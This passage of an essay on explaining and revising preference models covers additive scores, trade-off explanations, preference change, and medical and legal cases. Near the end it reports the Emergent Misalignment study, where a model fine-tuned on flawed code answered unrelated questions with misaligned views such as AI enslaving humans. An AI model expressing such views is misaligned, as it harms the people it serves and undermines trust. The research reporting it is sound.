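The effects add up to x's lead of 18 points. Biology's effect, 126 points, stands out, and *User Explanation* describes a method that Klein and Shortliffe published in 1994 for finding such unusually large weighted differences. But x loses 184 points elsewhere, which is more than it gains from biology alone or from any two of its three advantages, so it needed all three to win.

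The table discloses the whole model, and some people would regard the result as self-evident. Ouerdane, in *Designing and computing explanations for comparisons inferred from an additive value model*, disagrees. Like "0.7 on price" for a hotel, the effects mean nothing outside the formula. Her remedy is to break the comparison into trade-offs that an examiner can judge without seeing the weights:

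1. Eighteen more marks in biology more than make up for ten fewer in diagnosis and nine fewer in epidemiology (126 points against 114).
2. Eight more marks in forensic pathology and six more in genetics together more than make up for ten fewer in chemistry (76 points against 70).

These two statements are the premises of a derivation. Replacing candidate y's grades in biology, diagnosis and epidemiology with x's gives an imaginary candidate who is better than y by the first trade-off. Also replacing the grades in forensic pathology, genetics and chemistry gives x, who is better than the imaginary candidate by the second trade-off. Preference is transitive, so x is better than y.

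The argument has the same form as a chain of improving flips in a CP-net, although each step changes several grades at once. The examiner can also dispute individual steps. If she thinks that no biology grade can make up for a weak one in diagnosis, she can reject the first trade-off and so identify a place where the weights misrepresent her view.

This weakens the argument for logical models. If an additive score can support a derivation from premises that the user understands, she does not need a logical model to get one. However, a derivation from an additive score has two weaknesses that a lexicographic one avoids.

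The first is that the pairing of subjects is partly arbitrary. Biology also makes up for chemistry and epidemiology, by 126 points to 124, which leaves forensic pathology and genetics to cover diagnosis, by 76 to 60. Both derivations are valid, and every trade-off in them is true of the model, but the program reached its ranking just by adding up the points. An examiner who saw only one derivation might wrongly think that genetics mattered because of x's poor grade in chemistry.

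The phrase "more than make up for" also hides how close the result was. With 86 marks in biology instead of 89, x would have lost. The program could easily add this fact, and an examiner would probably want it.

Such simple trade-offs do not always exist. Ouerdane limits trade-offs to one advantage against one or more disadvantages, or several advantages against one disadvantage, because people find it hard to weigh two against two. One-for-one trade-offs would not explain the result for x and y, since neither forensic pathology nor genetics alone outweighs any of x's disadvantages.

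A program can easily find a set of one-for-one trade-offs by sorting the advantages and disadvantages by size, pairing them in order from the largest down, and checking that each advantage is at least as large as the disadvantage paired with it. If a trade-off may contain two advantages or two disadvantages, determining whether an explanation exists is NP-complete. This is a worst-case result, but in tests with up to 40 criteria, standard optimisation software found the shortest explanations in well under a second.

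Manuel Amoussou, Ouerdane and colleagues published these results in 2026. According to Ouerdane's summary, the two permitted forms of trade-off together explained more than 90% of comparisons in synthetic data, and the share seemed to approach 100% as the number of criteria grew. No set of such trade-offs can explain the score's ranking in the remaining comparisons.

The team also applied the method to a logistic regression, a statistical model that adds up weighted inputs to estimate a probability. The model used nine measurements of a tissue sample to estimate how likely a breast tumour was to be malignant. The method explained more than 99% of the comparisons between samples. In one comparison, scoring five points higher on "bare nuclei" outweighed scoring six points lower on uniformity of cell size, three lower on marginal adhesion and one lower on the size of single epithelial cells.

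A pathologist cannot judge this trade-off just by consulting her own priorities, as the examiner can, because the relative importance of bare nuclei and cell size depends on how tumours behave. The derivation shows how the model ranked the samples but, like MYCIN's traces, gives no reason to believe the rule. It also relies on the model being a sum, so it would not work directly on a neural network.

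### When the weights are only partly known

Unlike Ouerdane's examiner, a program that has asked a traveller only a few questions does not have a complete set of weights, and many sets may fit her answers. The cautious approach is to rank one hotel above another only if every set that fits does so. This avoids claiming more precision than her answers support, but there may be infinitely many such sets, and the program cannot show them all to her.

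*Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps* (Belahcene, Labreuche and colleagues, 2015) explains such rankings in small steps. A preference swap compares two options that differ on just two criteria, with each option better on one. For instance, a traveller might give up breakfast to get a swimming pool, all else being equal.

Ouerdane illustrates the method with hotels that have six yes-or-no features. A traveller has compared four pairs of hotels. After removing what the hotels in each pair have in common, her answers are:

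1. Wi-fi is at least as good as a low tourist tax.
2. A low tax and a pool are at least as good as a central location and a sports hall.
3. A central location and a sports hall are at least as good as a low tax and breakfast.
4. Breakfast and wi-fi are at least as good as a pool and a sports hall.

She has never compared a pool with breakfast. But answers 2 and 3 imply that a low tax and a pool are at least as good as a low tax and breakfast. Cancelling the low tax leaves a pool at least as good as breakfast.

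Suppose the program now recommends a hotel with wi-fi and a pool over one with a low tax and breakfast, where the two are otherwise alike. It can explain this with two swaps: she prefers the pool to breakfast, and wi-fi to the low tax. Each swap follows from what she has told it. (Strictly, her answers allow her to be indifferent.)

*Comparing Options with Argument Schemes Powered by Cancellation* builds a system on cancelling common features. A program can determine in polynomial time whether a preference follows from the user's statements, but finding the shortest explanation is NP-complete.

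Cancellation also relies on an assumption that the explanation omits, the same independence assumption behind the additive score. If the traveller wants breakfast only when the hotel is far from any café, she might accept every swap and still have good reason to reject the conclusion.

Some recommendations that follow from her answers cannot be explained by swaps. For example, her answers imply that a central location and wi-fi are at least as good as a low tax and breakfast. Combining answers 3 and 4 and cancelling breakfast and the sports hall shows that a central location and wi-fi are at least as good as a low tax and a pool. A pool is at least as good as breakfast, so the recommendation follows. But the obvious pair of swaps would need a central location to be at least as good as breakfast, which her answers do not settle.

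*Questionable Stepwise Explanations for a Robust Additive Preference Model* allows the program to use such a swap if it is compatible with her answers. The program is then in effect suggesting that she might prefer a central location to breakfast. If she agrees, she has a simple explanation and the program has new information about her preferences. If she disagrees, the recommendation still stands because it follows from her four answers together, but the program has to explain it another way.

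A derivation can also be too long to serve as an explanation. Belahcene and colleagues prove that a chain of swaps can be arbitrarily long in general. When every criterion has only two levels, as in the hotel example, the chain has a maximum length, and they give an algorithm for finding the chain.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

*User Explanation* reproduces Tintarev and Masthoff's list of seven aims for explanations in recommender systems, which include increasing users' trust, persuading them to buy, helping them make good decisions and letting them tell the system that it is wrong. These aims can conflict, because an explanation that persuades users to accept every recommendation makes them less likely to notice a mistake.

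According to *User Explanation*, Ye and Johnson compared how traces, accounts of strategy and justifications from an expert system affected its users in 1995. They found that explanations made users more willing to accept the system's advice, and that justifications had the greatest effect. This fits what Clancey and Swartout had found missing from rule traces, but the study's evidence is about acceptance, and greater acceptance is an improvement only when the advice is good.

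Suppose a program's recommendations are correct in 80 cases out of 100, and explanations raise users' acceptance rate from 70% to 90% for correct and wrong recommendations alike. Users then accept 16 more correct recommendations and 4 more wrong ones. Whether they decide better overall depends on what they would have done without the advice. But they are no better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones, which an explanation should help them do.

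Southwick proposes a stricter test of an explanation than whether it satisfies the user, who may be happy with a conclusion and still lack what she would need to refute it. The user should understand the conclusion well enough to take responsibility for acting on it, and Southwick judges the explanation by how well she can act on the conclusion or refute it.

The tetracycline rule shows why justifications might do well on this test. A doctor who sees only a trace of the rule "do not prescribe to children under eight" can obey it or ignore it, but the trace would not help her recognise an exception. If she knows that the danger is stained teeth, she can decide that treating a life-threatening infection matters more when no other drug will work.

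To test whether explanations improve decisions in this way, an experiment has to include some wrong recommendations and measure how often users reject them with and without the explanation. The breast cancer study with simulated patients could not test this, because the program's advice matched the expert panel's in every test case.

### Is publishing the formula enough?

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the European Court of Justice ruled on what an explanation has to contain. The Austrian customer who could not get a phone contract had received an explanation of a kind. The company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score that indicated very good credit, although she had actually been assessed as unable to afford the contract.

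An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the company to disclose much more, including the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The company would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that the customer could check the information.

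The Court of Justice set a different standard. The company has to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used, even if the calculation is complex. The Court accepts neither a bare formula nor a description of every step. It reasoned that the customer cannot effectively use her right to contest the decision without understanding the reasons for it.

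Of the four kinds of explanation, disclosing the model and tracing every step both fall short if the user cannot follow them. The words "actually applied" also rule out an explanation that is simple but untrue. "Equal weighting" is easy to understand, but it did not explain why the company had rejected a customer with an apparently excellent score. The Court held that the company must explain this discrepancy if the Austrian court confirms it.

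An additive score can easily show how different data would have changed the result, which is the kind of answer the Court suggested. For example, a difference of three marks in biology would have moved x out of first place. With a logical model, we can do the same by changing a fact and repeating the derivation. The ruling therefore gives logical models no special advantage over readable scores.

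Such an answer can show which facts affected the decision without justifying their use. If the customer learned that she would have got the contract with a different address, she would know what to challenge, but not why an address should count against anyone. The right at issue is a right to have the company explain the principles it applied, which it could do without showing that they were good.

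The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, which can include scores used in decision support. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* cites an earlier ruling, from 2023, on the German credit agency SCHUFA, which held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. A company that produces such scores therefore cannot avoid the duty to explain them just because somebody else makes the final decision.

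## Revising a preference by editing its reasons

A person who reads a program's reasons for ranking her options may disagree with the ranking, with one of the reasons or with a fact behind it. In a logical model, she can edit the reason or the fact and have the program derive the ranking again. How reliably this works depends partly on the kind of change she wants to make.

### New preferences, new facts and new priorities

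Preferences change for at least three reasons. A person may accept a new preference (for instance, on a friend's advice), she may learn a fact, or her priorities may shift.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example from Jérôme Lang and Leendert van der Torre to show how a new fact can change a preference. A diner wants to eat her sushi, learns that the cook made it with old fish, and no longer wants it. She presumably still cares about good food and about not getting ill. A program that stores facts separately from priorities only has to record that this fish is old, and it can recommend sushi again tomorrow. A program that recorded only her refusal might infer that she no longer likes sushi.

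Lang and van der Torre propose eight principles for changes of this kind. According to one, a person's preferences should not change when she learns something she already expected. If a diner took it for granted that the fish was fresh, her preferences should stay the same when the waiter confirms it. The principle works less well for a patient who expects a clear biopsy result but won't book a holiday until he has it, because it doesn't distinguish between expecting a result and being certain of it.

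When a preference changes, it is not always clear whether a fact or a priority has changed. When Alice, the house buyer, won the lottery, de Jongh and Liu had her move quality to the top of her list. She could instead have kept cost first and raised her budget, so that d3 became affordable. All three houses would then tie on cost, quality would put d3 first, and neighbourhood would put d1 above d2. Either way, the ranking is d3, d1, d2. *Deontic Logic and Preference Change*, by van Benthem and Liu, cites this example as fitting both descriptions.

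The choice of description affects how other houses rank. Suppose a fourth house, d4, is of good quality but is in a bad neighbourhood and exceeds even Alice's new budget. It ranks above d1 and d2 if she now puts quality first, but comes last if only her budget has changed.

### Changing a ranking without its reasons

In 1995, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson distinguished four operations on preferences, which the encyclopedia summarises:

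- Revision accepts a new preference, such as "d3 is better than d1".
- Contraction gives up an existing preference.
- Addition brings a new option into consideration, such as a house that has just come on the market.
- Subtraction removes an option, such as a house that someone else has bought.

Hansson modelled these operations on theories of belief revision, in which a person who must give up some beliefs uses an order of priority to keep the change small. He argued that such priorities are unsuitable for preferences, because a person can accommodate a new preference by moving either of the two options it compares. Suppose Alice ranks the houses d1, d2, d3 and then decides that d3 is better than d1. She can move d3 up, giving d3, d1, d2, or move d1 down, giving d2, d3, d1.

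Hansson proposed choosing the new ranking most similar to the old one. But both new rankings reverse two of the three pairs of houses, so they are equally similar to the old one if we measure similarity by counting reversed pairs.

House d1 has everything on Alice's list that d2 has, and a good neighbourhood as well, so no ordering of her three priorities puts d2 above d1. This rules out every ranking except the first (d3, d1, d2).

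Alechina, Liu and Logan, in *Efficient minimal preference change*, give an example where the choice matters more. A shopper ranks four fruits in the order apple, pear, orange, banana. She then learns that bananas are much healthier than apples and comes to prefer them to apples. To avoid a contradiction, she has to give up her preference for apples over bananas and enough others that it no longer follows by transitivity. She can do this in two equally small ways:

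| Preferences she gives up, besides apple over banana | New order |
|---|---|
| Pear over banana, orange over banana | banana, apple, pear, orange |
| Apple over pear, apple over orange | pear, orange, banana, apple |

In the first case bananas go from last place to first, and in the second apples go from first place to last. Alechina and colleagues' algorithm produces the first result, but nothing in the shopper's preferences favours it. Her reason might support it, because bananas belong at the top if they are also healthier than pears and oranges and health now comes first for her.

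This algorithm takes time proportional to the number of options, but finding the smallest change is NP-hard if the shopper wants to give up several preferences at once.

Some of the missing guidance may come from the preferences themselves. In *Preference change and conservatism*, Grüne-Yanoff compares Hansson's model with Richard Bradley's Bayesian model and objects that Bradley's leaves out information about similarity and incompleteness. For example, if Alice sees d1 and d2 as similar houses, she will probably want to move them up or down her ranking together.

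### Suggestions, commands and the top of the list

Van Benthem and Liu describe changes to a ranking in a way that allows comparison with changes to a list of priorities. Their weakest operation is a suggestion. In an example from *Dynamic Logic of Preference Upgrade*, someone is indifferent between taking a trip and staying at home when a friend says "Let's take a trip!" If she accepts the suggestion, she no longer considers staying at home at least as good as the trip, but she still considers the trip at least as good as staying at home, so she now prefers the trip.

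A suggestion only removes comparisons. If she could not compare the trip with staying at home, there is nothing to remove, and she still has no preference. If she was instead indifferent between them, the first suggestion leaves her preferring the trip. If another friend then persuades her to consider staying at home, the second suggestion removes the remaining comparison, and she can no longer compare the two options.

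A command can also add comparisons. The operation for this is called a radical upgrade. It puts every option with a certain property above every option without it, and keeps the old order within each group. For a property Q, the two operations produce these new relations, written ≽′:

Suggestion: x ≽′ y if x ≽ y, except where y has Q and x lacks it.

Radical upgrade: x ≽′ y if x has Q and y lacks it, or if they agree on Q and x ≽ y.

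Alice's original ranking was d1, d2, d3, and only d3 is of good quality. A radical upgrade with quality moves d3 to the top and leaves d1 above d2, so her new ranking is d3, d1, d2.

She gets the same result by editing her list. If she moves quality to the top, it becomes

quality ≫ cost ≫ neighbourhood.

House d3 is the only one of good quality, so it comes first. The other two tie on quality and cost, but d1 is in the better neighbourhood, so the new order is again d3, d1, d2.

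Van Benthem and Liu show that placing a property at the top of a priority base always produces the radical upgrade with that property. If two options differ on the property, the one that has it ranks higher. If they agree on it, the old list ranks them as before. When the property was already further down the list, as quality was, the lower copy makes no difference, because any two options compared on it have already tied on the same property at the top.

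A suggestion also corresponds to an edit of Alice's list, but the result is no longer strictly ordered. She has to add quality alongside her existing list without ranking it against anything there. One house is then at least as good as another only if it is at least as good according to both the old list and quality.

| Change to the list | Change to the ranking | Result for the three houses |
|---|---|---|
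| Put quality beside the list | suggestion | d1 above d2, d3 incomparable with both |
| Put quality at the top | radical upgrade | d3, d1, d2 |
| Add a new property at the bottom | breaks ties only | d1, d2, d3 |

If the program can report which of these changes it has made, Alice has a good idea of what to expect. For instance, adding a garden at the bottom of her list cannot reverse any existing strict preference.

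### Why deletion needs the reasons

All the changes in the table can be calculated from the old ranking and the facts about the new property. But Liu (2011) showed in *A Two-Level Perspective on Preference* that deleting a priority has no counterpart definable on the ranking alone.

A second buyer, Daniel, has the same three priorities as Alice in the same order, but he puts being near a station above them. Houses d1 and d2 are near a station, and d3 is not. Alice and Daniel both rank the houses d1, d2, d3. Each of them then deletes their own top priority.

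| | List after deletion | New ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | quality ≫ neighbourhood | d3, d1, d2 |
| Daniel | cost ≫ quality ≫ neighbourhood | d1, d2, d3 |

Alice and Daniel start with the same ranking and make the same kind of change, but only Alice's ranking changes as a result. No rule that takes only the old ranking as input can produce both results, so a program must keep the list of reasons to work out what follows when somebody withdraws one.

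This is a good argument for storing reasons, but a readable score stores them too. Suppose the weights are 4 for cost, 2 for quality and 1 for neighbourhood, and Alice deletes the weight for cost. House d3 then has 3 points, d1 has 1 and d2 has none, which gives the same ranking as the shortened list. Liu's result counts against programs that keep only a ranking, or only a total for each option.

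Mismatches also occur in the other direction. *Preference and Priorities* studies ways of giving up part of a ranking and shows that some definable changes to rankings have no matching operation on priority graphs, which are priority bases that need not form a single line. A user who knows exactly how she wants the ranking to change may therefore find no general edit to her reasons that produces that change.

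### A dialogue about a disagreement

A user often first notices that a ranking looks wrong. Visser and colleagues designed a dialogue that starts from this disagreement to find which part of the model to change. It uses the deciding criteria from their explanation method, but here the user gives the explanation.

Suppose the program has Alice's original list and ranks d2 above d3, but she says that she prefers d3. The program asks why, and she answers that d3 is of better quality. The program then compares this answer with its model:

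1. If it had d3 down as no better in quality, it would ask her to explain that.
2. If quality were not on the list, it would add it.
3. If a more important criterion also separates the houses, it asks about that one.

The third step applies here because cost ranks above quality and favours d2. The program prompts Alice with "What about cost?" She can answer in three ways, each leading to a different edit. The table shows how each edit affects two further comparisons. Houses d4 and d5 are both over budget. House d4 is of good quality but in a bad neighbourhood, while d5 is of poor quality but in a good neighbourhood.

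| Alice's answer | Edit | d2 or d4? | d2 or d5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The seller has cut the price of d3, so I can afford it." | correct a fact | d2 | d2 |
| "Quality matters more to me than cost." | put quality above cost | d4 | d2 |
| "Cost doesn't matter, because my employer is paying." | remove cost | d4 | d5 |

All three edits give the ranking d3, d1, d2 for the original houses. If the program had recorded only that Alice prefers d3 to d2, it would have had to guess what she thinks of d4 and d5.

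The new ranking also depends on her first answer. If she had said that she preferred d3 for its neighbourhood, and that this mattered more than cost and quality, the new ranking would have been d1, d3, d2. The dialogue continues until the preference she stated follows from the model for the reasons she gave.

The method assumes that the user's explanation has one of the forms the program can generate, such as "Because of the quality". "I ranked surgery last because I live alone" does not, since living alone is a fact about the patient, not a criterion for comparing treatments. Somebody would have to translate it into a criterion, such as being able to recover without help, and add facts about which treatments allow this. Visser and colleagues leave the explanation of facts to other research, and they had not implemented the dialogue or tested it on users when they published it.

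They also left open how to keep earlier answers valid. Suppose Alice has told the program that cost matters more to her than neighbourhood and, on another occasion, that neighbourhood matters more than quality. She now says that quality matters more than cost. Each answer makes sense for the two houses she was comparing, but together they form a loop, so no ranked list can satisfy all three. A program can easily detect the loop, but it has to ask her which answer to withdraw.

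An edit can also invalidate an earlier answer without creating a loop. If Alice removes cost from the list, the program can no longer reproduce any explanation in which she cited cost. One precaution is to store every comparison she has made, check them all after each edit, and show her any whose result has changed. She may have changed her mind about some of them, so the program should not simply block the edit.

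### Editing weights

A program that uses an additive score can hold much the same dialogue. If Alice says that quality matters more than cost, the program can swap their weights, giving quality 4 and cost 2. House d3 then scores 5, d1 scores 3 and d2 scores 2, so the order stays the same.

The effects of smaller edits are harder to foresee. If the program raises the weight of quality from 2 to 3.5 and leaves cost at 4, the totals are 5 for d1, 4 for d2 and 4.5 for d3. House d3 is now above d2, as Alice wanted. But quality and neighbourhood together now outweigh cost, and she might not notice this from the new weight alone. It may also be exactly the trade-off she wants, which a strict list cannot express.

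When there are only a few criteria, a logical model has a modest advantage over a weighted score. The user can state the edit in words and see what kind of comparisons it will affect, whereas the effect of a new weight depends on all the other weights.

### The asthma rule

The best-known case for editable models comes from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project that tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. The researchers measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. A neural network reached 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77.

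Another method in the project learned readable rules from the same data. One of its rules was that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which reduced their risk below that of other patients. A program that used the rule to send these patients home would have denied them the treatment that lowered their risk.

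The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients, despite its accuracy. It had presumably learned the same pattern about asthma, which they could have corrected, but it might also have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed.

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model that adds up a separate curve for each input and a limited number of terms for pairs of inputs. On data from 14,199 patients, it had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest (a black box that combines many decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. Its terms showed the asthma pattern and similar patterns for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. A doctor could correct any of these by changing one term without altering the others.

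This shows that people can find and correct an error in a model they can read, in this case with no loss of accuracy. But the 2015 model is a scoring model that does not derive its results from reasons, so the example supports additive scores as much as it supports logic.

Reading the model was also not enough to repair it. The asthma term did not show that intensive care was responsible, so someone who knew how hospitals treated these patients had to explain it. The data could not show how many of them would have died without intensive care, so a doctor who removes the misleading term needs other evidence to decide what should replace it.

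### Thousands of readable rules

Alice's list has three entries, but programs with many factual rules are much harder to maintain, even if every rule is readable. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) describes XCON, a program that Digital Equipment Corporation used to work out the configuration of computer systems. After seven years it had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year, or roughly 12 every working day.

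XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, and its developers were rewriting it in a new language to make it easier to maintain. In a program of this kind, the conclusion of one rule can satisfy the conditions of another, so an engineer who understands a rule perfectly may still not foresee the effects of changing it. Alice's priorities cause less trouble because they interact only when a higher one overrides a lower one.

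Compton and Jansen (1990), in *A philosophical basis for knowledge acquisition*, propose "ripple-down rules" as a response to the maintenance problem, and their method also bears on the question that Visser and colleagues left open. When an expert corrects a wrong conclusion, the program attaches the new rule as an exception to the rule that produced it, so the new rule applies only where the old one would have. The program also stores the case that prompted each rule, and the expert has to name a feature that distinguishes the new case from the stored one. This keeps the new rule from changing the answer for the stored case. The drawback is that the same piece of knowledge may have to be entered in several places.

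### Side effects in learned models

Learned models avoid the work of writing rules, but the effects of changing one can be hard to predict. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested methods that insert a single new fact into a language model by altering its parameters. If somebody inserts the fact that Jack is Johnny Depp's son, for example, the model should also treat him as the brother of Depp's daughter. Across 5,000 edits, the methods often failed to make such related changes. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

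A logical model would derive the second fact from the first using the rule "two children of the same parent are siblings", but only if somebody had written that rule. A language model has learned a vast number of such connections without anyone having to write them.

Retraining a model can also change far more than its developers intend. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of the retrained model's answers were misaligned. Some, for example, recommended that AI enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

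In a control experiment, the training examples contained the same insecure code, but the user requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The resulting model did not show the same broad change. The apparent reason for writing the code therefore greatly affected what the model learned, although the researchers never edited a reason directly.

These experiments concern general-purpose language models, and a small program that scores hotels on four criteria is much less likely to behave unexpectedly. But they do show that testing can miss changes nobody thought to look for. After Alice's list is edited, a program can check all eight kinds of house that her three properties allow. Developers can also test a retrained language model on stored cases, but someone checking whether the model in the second experiment wrote better or worse code would have had no obvious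 reason to ask it about enslaving humans.

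## What is lost in precision

The readable pneumonia model lost no accuracy, but it worked by adding up numbers. A model that derives its ranking from ordered reasons uses less information, so it can be less precise in three ways. It may be unable to tell two options apart. It may rank one above the other without showing how much better it is. And if it classifies cases, such as patients by diagnosis, it may get more of them wrong.

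### Telling options apart

Alice's three yes-or-no properties sort houses into at most eight levels. Two houses with the same properties tie, even if both are within her budget and one costs half as much as the other. A score that used the actual prices would separate them.

Finer distinctions are useful only if the data can support them. In the example of the two medical candidates, x was ahead of y by 18 points. If each grade has an independent random error with a standard deviation of two marks, then with the weights in that example the difference between the totals has a standard deviation of about 49 points. The lead is therefore weak evidence that x is the better student, and a less precise model that treated the two as equal would be almost as accurate.

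### The size of a difference

Hotels C and D in the opening example both have two stars. C has a restaurant and a commute of 20 minutes instead of D's 30, and it costs $50 instead of $40. Many travellers would pay the extra $10, but few would pay an extra $210 if C cost $250.

A purely ordinal model records only which of the two hotels is better on each criterion. At both $50 and $250, D is cheaper and C has the restaurant and the shorter commute, so any rule the model uses to combine these facts must give the same recommendation at both prices. A rule that puts cost first always recommends D, and one that counts criteria always recommends C.

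One obvious repair is to ignore small differences. Suppose a traveller takes the cheaper hotel unless the prices are within $20 of each other, in which case she takes the one with the shorter commute. She is offered three hotels:

| Hotel | Cost | Commute |
|---|---|---|
| P | $40 | 40 min |
| Q | $55 | 30 min |
| R | $70 | 20 min |

Q beats P and R beats Q on commute, but P beats R because it is $30 cheaper. The repair has produced a cycle like the stamp collector's. Fixed price bands avoid the cycle because each hotel stays in the same band in every comparison. But if one band ends at $50 and cost comes first, a hotel at $49 beats one at $51 no matter what else the more expensive one offers.

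### When the reasons leave the choice open

A logical model may also leave two options unranked, which is little help to someone who has to choose between them. As we saw, a CP-net with ten independent two-valued variables orders only about 11% of pairs.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a public dispute that stopped at this point. The Denver police wanted new handgun ammunition that would be better at stopping an attacker from firing back. Opponents, including the American Civil Liberties Union, objected that it would cause worse injuries. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked the policymakers what a bullet should and should not do, and had ballistics experts rate the available bullets on those criteria. Eight of the bullets had no rival that was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The policymakers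 could not agree on how to weight the criteria, so Hammond and Adelman proposed weighting them equally. One bullet then scored highest, and the city council accepted it.

The new bullet was more effective than the old one and less likely to cause injury, so an ordinal comparison was enough to show it was an improvement. But the city needed weights, or some other tie-breaker, to choose it from the eight.

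Incomparability was a defect here because the police had to buy something, but it accurately reflected what the policymakers had agreed on. Their stated reasons did not support equal weights over any others, and a program that displayed only the winning total would have hidden this. The program could instead show the eight remaining bullets, report that the agreed reasons do not narrow the choice further, and ask whether stopping power or safety matters more.

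A scoring model can also be programmed to give no answer, for instance when the leading option is ahead by less than the likely error. Somebody has to add that rule, whereas a logical model leaves the options unranked by default. To judge either kind of program fairly, we need to know how often it gives an answer and how often its answers are right.

### Rules and probabilities in diagnosis

Fox and Krause argue that people overstate the need for precision. They rely on a comparison that Fox and colleagues published in 1980, in which a rule-based program diagnosed five gastrointestinal conditions about as accurately as a probabilistic one. The probabilistic program used a table of how often each symptom occurs with each disease, which the researchers had compiled from a patient database. The other applied rules such as "if the patient is elderly and has lost weight, then maybe cancer".

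Both programs were wrong about roughly three patients in ten, but their overall accuracy does not show whether these were the same patients. Missing a cancer is much worse than confusing two kinds of ulcer, and two programs with the same accuracy can differ in how often they make each error.

Fox and Krause also cite O'Neil and Glowinski, who in 1990 classified patients by whether they had had a heart attack. A simple rule without weights did as well as a precise probabilistic calculation.

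Fox and Krause's third medical example looks less favourable to a symbolic approach in the original paper. Chard (1991), in *Qualitative Probability versus Quantitative Probability in Clinical Diagnosis*, used a computer simulation of a case of pelvic infection to compare exact probabilities with two or three categories, such as "likely" and "unlikely". The categories worked almost as well for conditions with a prior probability of at least 0.2, but they "completely ignored" conditions with a prior probability of 0.03 or less. Fox and Krause report Chard as concluding that a symbolic approach would have no disadvantage as long as it could pick up the less common conditions, which the categories failed to do in the simulation.

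A made-up example shows how this can happen. A common disease has a prior probability of 0.3 and a rare one 0.02. A certain finding occurs in 2% of patients with the common disease and 80% of those with the rare one. To compare the diseases, we multiply each prior by the frequency of the finding:

| | Common disease | Rare disease |
|---|---|---|
| Exact frequencies | 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006 | 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016 |
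| "Unlikely" = 0.2, "likely" = 0.8 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016 |

With exact frequencies, the rare disease is the better diagnosis. With categories, a finding that is 40 times as frequent in the rare disease counts as only 4 times as frequent, which is too little to outweigh the disease's low prior.

Another coarse method, which replaces probabilities with something like orders of magnitude, has the opposite weakness. *An Experimental Comparison of Numerical and Qualitative Probabilistic Reasoning* reports a test of it on a car that would not start. The method identified the true fault as well as a numerical network did, but its performance became significantly worse when the prior probabilities of faults were above 0.03.

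This method treats explanations at each level of improbability as negligible beside those at the next more probable level. That is usually safe if each level is a hundred times less probable than the last, because it then takes a hundred explanations at one level to match a single explanation at the more probable level. If each level has 0.3 times the probability of the last, four explanations are enough to outweigh a more probable one. The lexicographic rule makes a similar assumption about criteria, and it too is safest when the gaps in importance are large.

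These comparisons mostly support coarse models, but not necessarily logical ones. Chard's program used its categories in Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for updating probabilities, so it still reached its diagnosis by calculating probabilities. Only the 1980 study compared probabilities with anything close to a logical model.

### Sudden failure

However, some evidence suggests that the choice of method does affect accuracy. Pathfinder was a program for diagnosing lymph node diseases. *Studies of Pathfinder Diagnostic Performance* reports that a simple Bayesian calculation did considerably better than certainty factors, the kind of number that MYCIN attached to its conclusions. A full Bayesian network, which also represented how the findings depended on one another, did best.

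In the same studies, probabilities wrongly set to zero led to misdiagnosis in 10% of cases. A zero means that a finding never occurs with a given disease. Bayes' theorem multiplies probabilities, so a single zero rules out the disease however strongly the other evidence points to it. An expert who enters a zero has in effect written a rule without exceptions, and the program can then fail in the way Fox and Krause feared expert systems might.

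*From Shallow to Deep Interactions Between Knowledge Representation, Reasoning and Machine Learning* (Amel, 2019) describes logic-based models as easy to interpret but more brittle "when coping with noisy data". For example, if a nurse forgets to record an elderly patient's weight loss, the rule about elderly patients who have lost weight does not apply at all. A probabilistic program would still use the remaining evidence.

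However, using probabilities does not make up for everything a program leaves out. Both programs in the 1980 comparison chose among five conditions, so either would presumably have misdiagnosed a patient with a sixth.

### Equal weights

Fox and Krause also rely on Dawes, who compared ways of weighting the predictors in an additive score. The simplest method puts all the predictors on the same scale, with higher values pointing to the same outcome, and adds them up with equal weights. The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with the outcomes, where 1 would be perfect. The regression weights come from one set of cases and the correlations from new cases.

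| Outcome | Data | Human judges | Equal weights | Regression weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 861 patients, 11 scores | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades | 90 students, 10 variables | 0.33 and 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 111 students, 3 variables | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Two groups of judges predicted the grades, and Dawes lists them as separate studies. His table therefore appears to show equal weights doing better in three cases out of four, when they did better on two of the three datasets. According to Dawes, regression needs 15 or 20 cases per predictor to outperform equal weights on new cases. The grade data had only nine students per variable. The psychiatric data had 78 patients per score, and regression did much better there.

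The exact weights often matter little because different weighted sums tend to agree. If X and Y are uncorrelated and vary equally, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80. A lexicographic rule, however, would rarely get past the first predictor, because exact ties are rare on finely graded test scores. With ten uncorrelated predictors on the same scale, the first one has a correlation of only about 0.32 with their sum. Equal weighting is compensatory, and its success is a reason to use all the predictors with rough weights, which a strict priority list does not do.

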